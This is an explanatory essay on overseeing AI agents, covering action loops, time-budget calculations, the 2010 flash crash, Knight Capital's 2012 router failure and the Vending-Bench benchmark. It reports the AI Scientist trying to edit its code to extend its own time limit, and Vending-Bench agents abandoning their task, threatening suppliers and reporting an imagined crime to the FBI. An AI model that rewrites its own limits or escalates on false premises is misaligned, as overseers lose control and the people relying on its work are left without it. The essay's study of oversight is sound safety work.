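# Human oversight of AI agents whose chains of action are hard to follow

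## What an action loop is, and what a person needs in order to stop one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and biologists use them to analyse measurements. In human oversight, a person called the overseer is supposed to follow what the agent does, notice when something goes wrong and stop it. Overseeing a chatbot is fairly easy because someone can read its text before acting on it, but an agent may change a file or spend money before anyone reads its output.

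Machines acted without asking long before AI agents existed, but people used to decide the steps in advance. In December 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguished between workflows, in which models and tools follow a path that a programmer has set, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, draws a similar line, using trading software as one of his examples. A trading program executes a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, so an engineer can inspect and test it before anyone puts the program to use. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, so the engineer has no finished plan to inspect. Foster regards the difference as one of degree, with planning software somewhere in the middle, and any agent is still limited by the tools and permissions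 it has.

### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. This cycle of acting, reading the result and choosing the next action is the action loop. According to Bolin, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the model only produces text and the surrounding software acts on the files, a check or a stop can be built into that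 software without any cooperation from the model.

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to put the telephone numbers in a staff list into international format and to keep them that way. The agent writes a short plan to find the local numbers, add the country codes and check the result. Its first tool call reads the list, which has sixty employees, fourteen of them with a number that lacks a country code. It then looks up the offices of those fourteen and finds that eleven are in London and three in Dublin. One of the London numbers is a digit short, so the agent searches last year's directory for the full number, which was not in its plan, and finds nothing. With its fourth call it writes the other thirteen numbers into the list in the new format, and with its fifth it reads the list back to confirm the changes. It ends by telling the manager that thirteen numbers are done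 and one is incomplete.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Here the gap looks tiny, and it starts at the words "keep them that way".

Suppose a payroll program shares the list and accepts only local numbers. It rewrites any number in another format and saves the list. The agent starts again whenever the list changes, finds thirteen numbers in the wrong format and corrects them, and then the payroll program changes them back. If each round takes a minute and the personnel system e-mails employees every time their details change, employees receive 26 e-mails per round, or 1,560 an hour.

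This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which an action changes the surroundings and that change prompts either more of the same action or a correction of it. Nobody designed this one. The agent is doing what the manager asked, the payroll program is doing what its maker intended, and each one's log contains only successful saves.

### Why an overseer loses track

The manager might miss what is going on for any of four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

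The actions may come too fast for a person to check. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that if a computer decides more quickly than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge more generally whether its decisions look acceptable. Even that is harder with an agent, because its plan often changes during the run. Pausing the agent helps with the problem of speed.

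Pausing agents does not reduce how much an overseer has to read. Passi and Singh cite an experiment with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two birthplaces of American presidents within the United States lie farthest apart from west to east. To produce the answer, a pair of city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages. The log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An overseer can perhaps read one such log, but with hundreds of agents, as Foster points out, the problem becomes deciding which of them deserve any attention at all.

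Several systems may also interact, and then even a complete record of each can fail to show the overseer what is happening. The manager who reads only the agent's log sees an agent correcting telephone numbers. She has to read it alongside the payroll program's log, in order of time, to see that each save causes the next. Foster describes agent failures in which many locally reasonable decisions add up to a bad outcome. He compares reconstructing them to finding faults in distributed computer systems, where the investigator must establish which event depended on which. He reports that even the strongest models are still unreliable at identifying which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred. He cites the American stock market's flash crash of 2010 as a precedent for interacting agents.

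The last reason is that the record may not show why the agent took a step. This record, called a trace, contains the agent's actions and tool results, and sometimes its written reasoning. In Bolin's examples from Codex, a reasoning step appears as a short readable summary next to an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decode, so a user who wants to know why the agent ran a particular command has to rely on the summary. Passi and Singh say that users often cannot find out why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, even with all the available information. Passi and Singh also distrust explanations that come from the model, because these are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. That objection is strongest against explanations that a user requests afterwards. Reasoning that a model writes down before it acts may be better evidence, though it too can leave out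 what mattered.

### The four conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine analyses. In their study, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, they name four conditions of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. To step in before the e-mails became a nuisance, the manager with the staff list would need to know that the agent restarts on every change and that payroll uses the same file, see the saves alternating, and have some control over the agent's access to the list.

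Observation has the best illustration of the four. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the laboratory's tolerance, so the run would have passed. The researchers discovered only when they went through the procedure that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Someone who checked only the output would have missed the error and trusted the agent a little more the next time.

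It is easy to overestimate how much control people have over an agent. Passi and Singh recall the AI Scientist, an automated research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers set a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although the developers wanted it to make the experiments run faster. A limit that an agent can rewrite does not reliably constrain it. Foster recommends putting a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a spending cap or a permission gate, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent proposes. He would do this instead of trying to prove that the agent will never choose the action. An external stop likewise halts an agent without relying on it to read and obey a message. Coverage is a problem here too. According to Bolin, the restrictions that Codex places on its own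 command tool do not extend to tools that users connect from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

Passi and Singh found that builders of the agent systems they observed favour intervention, and to some extent control, over knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has been doing. The person answering the prompt may then be blamed for failures she had no real means of preventing, though legal responsibility is a separate matter. The evidence is qualitative, much of it from one laboratory, and the researchers there examined runs after they had ended, so it supports the claim about observation better than any claim about stopping an agent in time. Passi and Singh offer the four conditions as a framework and do not measure how much each contributes.

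### Approving beforehand or watching

Designers of oversight usually put the overseer in one of two positions. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the agent act freely and may intervene. If the manager were in the loop, she would get a prompt before each save, and by the second or third she would probably wonder why the same thirteen numbers had come back. If she were on the loop, she would find out about the problem when her colleagues complained about the e-mails.

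Practice seems to be shifting towards the second arrangement. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on the study, describes experienced users who let the agent approve its own steps, in some sessions for more than forty minutes, but who interrupt more often when something looks unusual. One likely cause of the shift is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many actions in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among its users. The frequent interruptions are mildly encouraging because they show that users noticed some things, though not how much they missed. Anthropic concluded from the study, in February 2026, that effective oversight will require new infrastructure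 for monitoring agents after deployment.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) doubt that either position suits an agent, because both depend on identifiable points at which a person can step in. Their example is a secretary agent that drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down low-priority requests for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she does her old job more slowly. If she only reviews the general pattern every so often, she is too late to stop the agent from sending a confidential remark to a journalist. Baum and colleagues would have her do most of the work earlier, by setting rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and by revising them after each period of use. They take the idea from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which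 divides the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. With an agent, they argue, the emphasis shifts from monitoring to the work before and after it, though she still monitors and intervenes on terms she has set in advance.

Some useful limits do not require anyone to foresee the particular accident. Nobody writing rules for the staff list would have thought of the payroll program, but the rule "Stop and ask if you are about to change the same entry for the third time" would have ended the loop within three minutes, whatever the agent was in a loop with. The software around the agent would have had to count the changes.

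### The time budget

Whether watching is enough depends on the kind of harm. Where harm continues until someone ends it, the loss is roughly

loss ≈ harm rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

The time to detect, or detection delay, runs from the start of a harmful sequence to the moment someone responsible learns of it. Foster describes an agent that looks after a company's cloud computers and responds to an anomaly by renting more capacity, with the cost becoming visible only after it has exceeded the budget. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the agent mistakes a slow database for a shortage of machines and spends $40 a minute on needless rental. An engineer notices after 45 minutes, needs 10 minutes to understand the problem and takes another 5 to stop it. The loss over those 60 minutes is $2,400. A spending alarm that cut detection to 5 minutes would reduce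 the total time to 20 minutes and the loss to $800. If detection still took 45 minutes but the engineer halved the time for deciding and stopping, she would save only $300.

The stopping time lasts until the harm ends, which can be well after the agent stops. An engineer who halts the agent but leaves the rented machines running is still paying $40 a minute for them.

Multiplying the rate of spending by time gives the loss only if the rate is steady, and a feedback loop can make the rate grow. For example, each new machine might send more queries to the slow database, which slows it further and leads the agent to rent more machines. If spending starts at $40 a minute and doubles every 15 minutes, the loss after T minutes is (40 × 15 / ln 2) × (2^(T/15) − 1) dollars, or about $13,000 after 60 minutes and $1,300 after 20. An alarm that lets the engineer stop the loop after 20 minutes instead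 of 60 therefore cuts the loss to about a tenth, compared with a third at a steady rate.

The calculation is different for a single irreversible action, because the entire loss occurs at once. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 e-mails a month for a law firm, and one in a thousand would carry a client's confidential file to the wrong person, at a cost of $30,000 each time. The firm can expect two such e-mails and a loss of $60,000 a month. That loss is the same whether a partner finds out after ten seconds or ten days, so only a check before sending can reduce it. If the check has a miss rate of 10 per cent, meaning that it lets through a tenth of the harmful actions, the expected loss falls to $6,000 a month.

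At half a minute per e-mail, such a check of all 2,000 takes almost 17 hours a month, and the reader's miss rate will probably soon rise above 10 per cent. If only 150 of them carry attachments to outside addresses, and all the dangerous ones are in that group, the check takes an hour and a quarter. Foster wants reversible actions to be marked in the systems that agents use, so that an agent can prefer those actions and needs stronger grounds for the rest. A designer can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. For example, if an outbox holds every message for ten minutes, a person who detects a problem in that time can still stop the message.

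### What automation leaves to people

The ten minutes that the engineer needed to understand the situation were a guess, and she would probably have needed longer, for reasons Bainbridge described. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate, including taking over when something abnormal happens. At that moment the operator needs to be more skilled than usual, but the automation has removed the daily practice that kept up the skill. Somebody who has spent years watching an automated process may therefore be an inexperienced operator. Bainbridge also noted that people who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time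 and decides on minimal information.

Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm is needed to detect rare faults, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. The half-hour figure may not apply directly to agents, whose logs tend to scroll continuously. The argument about practice applies more easily, since a programmer who no longer writes the code will know less about it when the agent damages it. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because they give people reason to relax. Bainbridge similarly thought that the most successful automated plants, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. She suggested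 a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, though people cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of.

Her advice on shutting down a process depends on how quickly it can fail. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

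## Two trading failures: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

In May 2010 and August 2012, people lost control of trading programs they were responsible for, and official investigators later reconstructed both failures in detail. These were simple programs, not AI agents, and each followed a rule that can be stated in a sentence or two. Even so, the people in charge could not tell what was happening at the time.

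### A selling program that followed the volume

In what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of that within about a quarter of an hour, with no news to explain either movement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, investigated it. The main account is their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on which the commissions themselves took no position.

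The account by the SEC and CFTC staffs begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market already unsettled that day by the European debt crisis. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so a seller gains when shares fall. The staffs did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed.

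The trader chose to sell the contracts with a program rather than through a broker or by hand. According to the summary of the findings in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program entered orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule was sensible in principle, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price. On 6 May the program finished in about twenty minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time.

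Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to avoid holding large positions. They soon wanted to sell the contracts they had just bought, but few other buyers wanted them. The fast traders therefore sold largely to one another, which the staffs called "hot-potato" trading, and each resale added to the trading volume. The selling program's rule counted these resales as a busy market, so a minute later the program used the higher volume as its new base and sold more, which gave the fast traders more contracts to resell. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

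A small model with invented figures shows how much the resales matter. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute on their own business, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times in all before it reaches someone who keeps it. The program's sales in one minute then determine its sales in the next:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × this minute's sales).

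If every buyer keeps what he buys, *m* is 1 and the program settles at selling 989 contracts a minute. With six changes of hands it settles at 1,957, and with ten at 9,000. Once *m* is above about 11, it sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts. The real market was much more complicated, but the model explains why testing such a program on an ordinary day would have revealed little: the rule stays the same, and the danger comes from how other traders respond.

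Nobody could see the whole loop. The fund company could see that its program was following its instructions. The exchange could see prices and orders. Other participants did not know how much the seller still had to sell, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades. A fast trader could see only that contracts were easy to buy and hard to resell.

### The five-second pause

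At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The mechanism guards against chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. The exchange pauses trading if such a chain would carry the price outside a permitted range. During the pause, participants can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

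The E-mini was then at its low for the day. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and there were more buyers. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange before a Senate committee, said that trading reopened at 1,056.75 and that the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The pause can't have greatly reduced the volume the program measured, because it lasted five seconds and the program looked back over a whole minute. The program also kept running. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, and it sold the rest while prices were rising. More people seem to have been willing to buy and keep the contracts after the pause. In the model's terms, the pause lowered *m*, and after that the same rule did no visible harm.

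The mechanism interrupted trading within four minutes of the start of the steepest fall. It reacted to price alone and needed no information about the mutual fund, the 9 per cent rule or the hot-potato trading. Regulators took nearly five months to diagnose the crash, publishing preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

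The five-second pause's contribution to the recovery is less certain than its timing suggests. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini to the millisecond. They also noticed that reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index had begun to arrive late at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the prices on their screens and returned when the labels explained those prices. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The market reached its low in the same second as the pause, which is evidence that the pause helped, but this was a single event that nobody can rerun without the pause.

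The pause also covered only one market, and individual shares kept falling after it. Aldrich and colleagues give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Dealers who had to quote a price but did not want to trade had left placeholder bids of a penny, and once the real bids were gone, sellers' orders were filled at those prices.

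### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the emphasis on one seller as soon as the report came out. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. It did more than half of its selling during the recovery. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported that some market participants did not believe the sale had caused the crash.

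The figure of 5 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. When fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, total volume rises and everyone else's share of it falls. The program also based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled in a minute, 9 per cent of the old figure would be only 4.5 per cent of the new one. Net sales are a better measure. The staffs calculated that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors like the fund, who trade to change their holdings rather than to profit from quick resale, sold more than 80,000 contracts net. The program sold 35,000, which was less than half of that total but a large share for one seller. CME Group's point about the recovery is harder to answer. If the program could sell some 40,000 contracts while the market was rising, its selling was dangerous only when buyers were scarce.

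The role of the fast traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied individual transaction records in the E-mini. The conclusion in slides on an earlier version of their research, *The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, is that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, in large volumes and with small holdings. That fits the regulators' account, because the fast traders' usual behaviour could become part of a harmful loop.

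Menkveld and Yueshen's study of fragmented markets, also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), offers a different explanation. Arbitrageurs normally buy in whichever market is cheaper and sell in the more expensive one, which keeps prices in line and lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. The study presents evidence, described in its abstract as suggestive, that this link broke down and left the fund dependent on local buyers. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the research adds that the shares whose prices first fell out of line between exchanges were also the first to crash. An overseer would have had to compare several markets to notice that warning.

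Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had contributed to the conditions behind it. Sarao practised spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. He settled the following year and admitted the allegations. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs ran for more than four hours on 6 May. Its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market, and the program changed them over 81,000 times so that they would hardly ever be filled. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest fall. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in a criminal case.

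Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the settlement, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. The orders were some way from the current price, and in their data, order imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They found the regulators' original account consistent with the evidence and built a simulation in which a large sell order in an unsettled market produces a flash crash without any news. Sarao's admission establishes what he did but does little to establish how much it mattered. Even the CFTC said only that his orders contributed to an imbalance, which contributed to a loss of buyers, which together with other events contributed to the crash.

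His case also shows how much reviewers can miss even when the record is complete. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy reported that the exchange's staff had reviewed a period with more than three million system messages and found no evidence of improper activity. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", which still seems about right.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

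Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, took part in about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault lay in a router, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled each customer's order. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded for a customer and stopped when the count matched the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another place in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone switched Power Peg on, the router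 would keep sending orders even after it had filled the customer's order.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody did.

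When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the exchanges for customer requests it had already filled. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the requests were complete, but the router never received that information.

This fault differs from the one in the flash crash, where each round of selling prompted the next. Knight's router sent orders without any prompting from the market, and it could not read their results because Knight had accidentally disconnected that step seven years earlier. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold roughly $3.15 billion of shares it did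 not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of employees, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even someone who opened one might not have worried, because Knight had retired Power Peg years before and "disabled" could suggest that nothing was wrong. The SEC thought that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the accident.

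When trading opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to any customer's order. The screen they were watching generated no alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know it already. When volume was high, the screen also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account collected positions from several sources, it was hard to tell where a given position came from. In terms of the four conditions of oversight, Knight's staff could observe the damage but lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

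### The repair that spread the fault

Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly.

Removing the new code from those seven servers made the problem worse, because only the new code had kept the faulty old code, Power Peg, out of use there. Undoing the latest change is a common response when software malfunctions, and it would have been right if the new code had been at fault. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, and the flag now switched on Power Peg, so the seven servers began to do what the eighth had done. If the router had been dividing orders evenly among its servers, this could have multiplied the faulty traffic by as much as eight, though the SEC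 did not quantify the increase.

The time budget from the previous section gives a rough estimate of what the delay cost. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. But Knight did not lose the money evenly over that time, since part of the loss depended on the prices at which it later closed its positions. If the repair made the losses grow faster towards the end, the first five minutes cost less than the average and an early stop would have saved more.

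Knight could have stopped the faulty trading early, without correctly diagnosing the fault, by disconnecting the router from the exchanges. This would have worked whether one server was misbehaving or all eight. The SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Without such guidance, an engineer has reason to hesitate, because the router handled 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed American shares, and disconnecting it on a suspicion leaves customers' orders unfilled. Trying a repair is safe only if the person making it understands the fault, even though it looks like the more moderate choice.

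Bainbridge's rule that a process which fails within seconds needs an automatic response applies here almost literally. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account for unmatched trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about the first second, before anyone could have read the number on the screen.

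### Choosing what to limit

A limit that triggers before anyone understands the activity will sometimes stop something harmless, which matters more when the stop is more disruptive. The Chicago pause lasted five seconds and cancelled nothing, so the exchange could reasonably trigger it on rather weak evidence. Shutting down a broker's router for a morning is far more disruptive. An account that collects miscellaneous positions from several systems might also go over $2 million when nothing is wrong, and a firm that has had to restart its router after a few false alarms will be tempted to raise the limit.

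The SEC mentioned a better measurement for this particular fault, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. It is hard to imagine anything but a fault turning 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, so this check would hardly ever raise a false alarm. Designing it still requires no knowledge of Power Peg or the eighth server, only some thought about what the router is for.

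Knight had a price check that stopped orders from going more than 9.5 per cent beyond the best price on the market. It did not apply to orders received before the opening, as the 212 had been, and it would not have caught faulty orders at ordinary prices. Each of Knight's orders was unremarkable on its own, and the harm came from their number.

### The safeguards that followed

After the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, starting with a trial in June 2010. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes on every American exchange. This addressed the problem with Accenture, where one market had paused trading while the others stayed open. The SEC also approved clearer rules on when exchanges could cancel plainly mistaken trades.

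In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to keep automatic controls between their systems and the market. The controls must block orders that are clearly mistaken or duplicated, and orders that would put the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

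The rule was in force before Knight's accident, and Knight believed that it complied. Its review had consisted largely of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened. It fixed that one system without considering whether similar failures could happen elsewhere. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error nobody noticed, confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

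Knight had already lost $460 million when it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how the firm installed software and handled incidents, and whether its capital limits could automatically block orders before they reached the market.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

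Automatic limits were easier to design in these two cases than they often are for AI agents. Everything a trading program does is an order with a price and a quantity, and every order passes through an exchange, so a designer can measure the program's activity there and limit it. An agent may rewrite a file, send an e-mail and change a customer's account within a minute, through three different tools, and no common unit measures the harm. Spending caps and limits on repeated actions also work well for agents. A limit on bad judgement is much harder to write, because an agent can delete the wrong database with a single command of ordinary size.

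Harmful trades are also easier to reverse than much of what agents do. Exchanges can cancel some trades, and a firm can sell what it bought by mistake, though at a loss. A market can also pause trading for everyone in it. Outside finance, an agent may use several companies' systems, and nobody has the authority to pause them all.

The trading programs were easier to investigate than AI agents are. Power Peg would have done the same thing on every run, so the test that Knight skipped in 2005 would have exposed the fault. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps, so a clean test is weaker evidence about its next run. Knight's router would also have stayed disconnected once someone disconnected it, whereas an agent may tamper with its limits, as the AI Scientist did.

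In one respect, a coding agent may be easier to oversee than Knight's router, which could not explain its actions in words or use the e-mails about Power Peg. An agent that reads error messages might have found the server that lacked the new code on its own, and its trace might have shown an engineer which change not to undo. It might also have misread the e-mails, as a person could have, and then made the wrong repair on seven servers faster than the technology team did.

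## An AI agent running a shop: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Knight Capital's router did its damage faster than anyone could read the screen, but a vending machine loses money slowly enough that the agent running it and the machine's owner have days to notice a mistake and step in. The difficulty here is common sense, meaning ordinary knowledge of how the world works and the habit of using it. A shopkeeper knows that parcels can arrive late and that goods must sell for more than they cost, and she stops to check when events make no sense. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies AI agents by having them run businesses, has tested whether agents do the same, first in a simulation and then in real shops.

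### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well AI models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The main agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods from them by e-mail and can check its storage room and its balance. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from price, weekday, season and weather. The main agent has access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price.

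Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A person who did the same task for five hours without preparation reached $844. Results varied widely between runs. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and its net worth grew in only three runs. The person did better than every model's worst run, but one human attempt gives little evidence of how much people's results would vary.

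### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and, like most of the failed runs, went wrong over a delivery. A wholesaler's confirmation e-mail gives the date on which goods should arrive, but they may not come until later that day. The agent treated its order as delivered before it arrived and told the helper to fill the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods were not there. To recover, the agent only needed to check the storage room again later.

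Instead it searched for a support team, which did not exist, to report a system failure. It had also misread the rules and expected to lose the business after ten days without sales. By its 193rd message it was writing to an "executive team" about imminent collapse, and at message 245 it gave notice that it was closing the business. It was still charged $2 a day for the location, which it took for theft. It complained to "all departments", and at message 359 it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The software around the model then sent a standard reminder to continue with the task. The agent replied that the business was dead and this was now a police matter. The software repeated the reminder until the run ended at message 1,076.

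Unlike the selling program in the flash crash, this agent did not need other traders to complete the loop. A routine charge and its own earlier messages were enough. After declaring the business closed, it treated each new fee as further evidence of a crime. The reminders to continue could not help much because they gave it no reason to doubt its conclusion.

Other runs ended differently after a similar start. Claude 3.5 Haiku looked for a delivery once, before it had arrived, and then e-mailed the wholesaler every day threatening legal action, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. The worst o3-mini run also began with a delivery that was still on its way. Later the agent started typing the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. After giving up on its business, it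 noticed the date on a delivery e-mail it had seen before, then restocked the machine and made sales.

Long runs give such errors many chances to start. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent goes off course on 1 per cent of days and never recovers. Its chance of getting through a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.5 per cent. If it errs just as often but has an even chance of recovering on each later day, the share of days it spends off course is, in the long run,

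error rate / (error rate + recovery rate) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5),

or about 2 per cent. An agent that often makes mistakes can therefore still run a shop if it, or somebody else, regularly puts them right.

### Whether the memory was full

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits do not explain the agents' breakdowns. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.167) between the average day on which sales stopped and the average day on which the agent's memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one.

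The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, although its memory took 111 days to fill. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a correlation that high would not prove that a full memory causes failure, since an agent that sends many messages a day will both fill its memory and use up its run in fewer days. The timing is better evidence, because some models failed long before their memory was full and the best ones failed long after. In the traces, agents also misread an e-mail about a delivery, which more memory would probably not have prevented.

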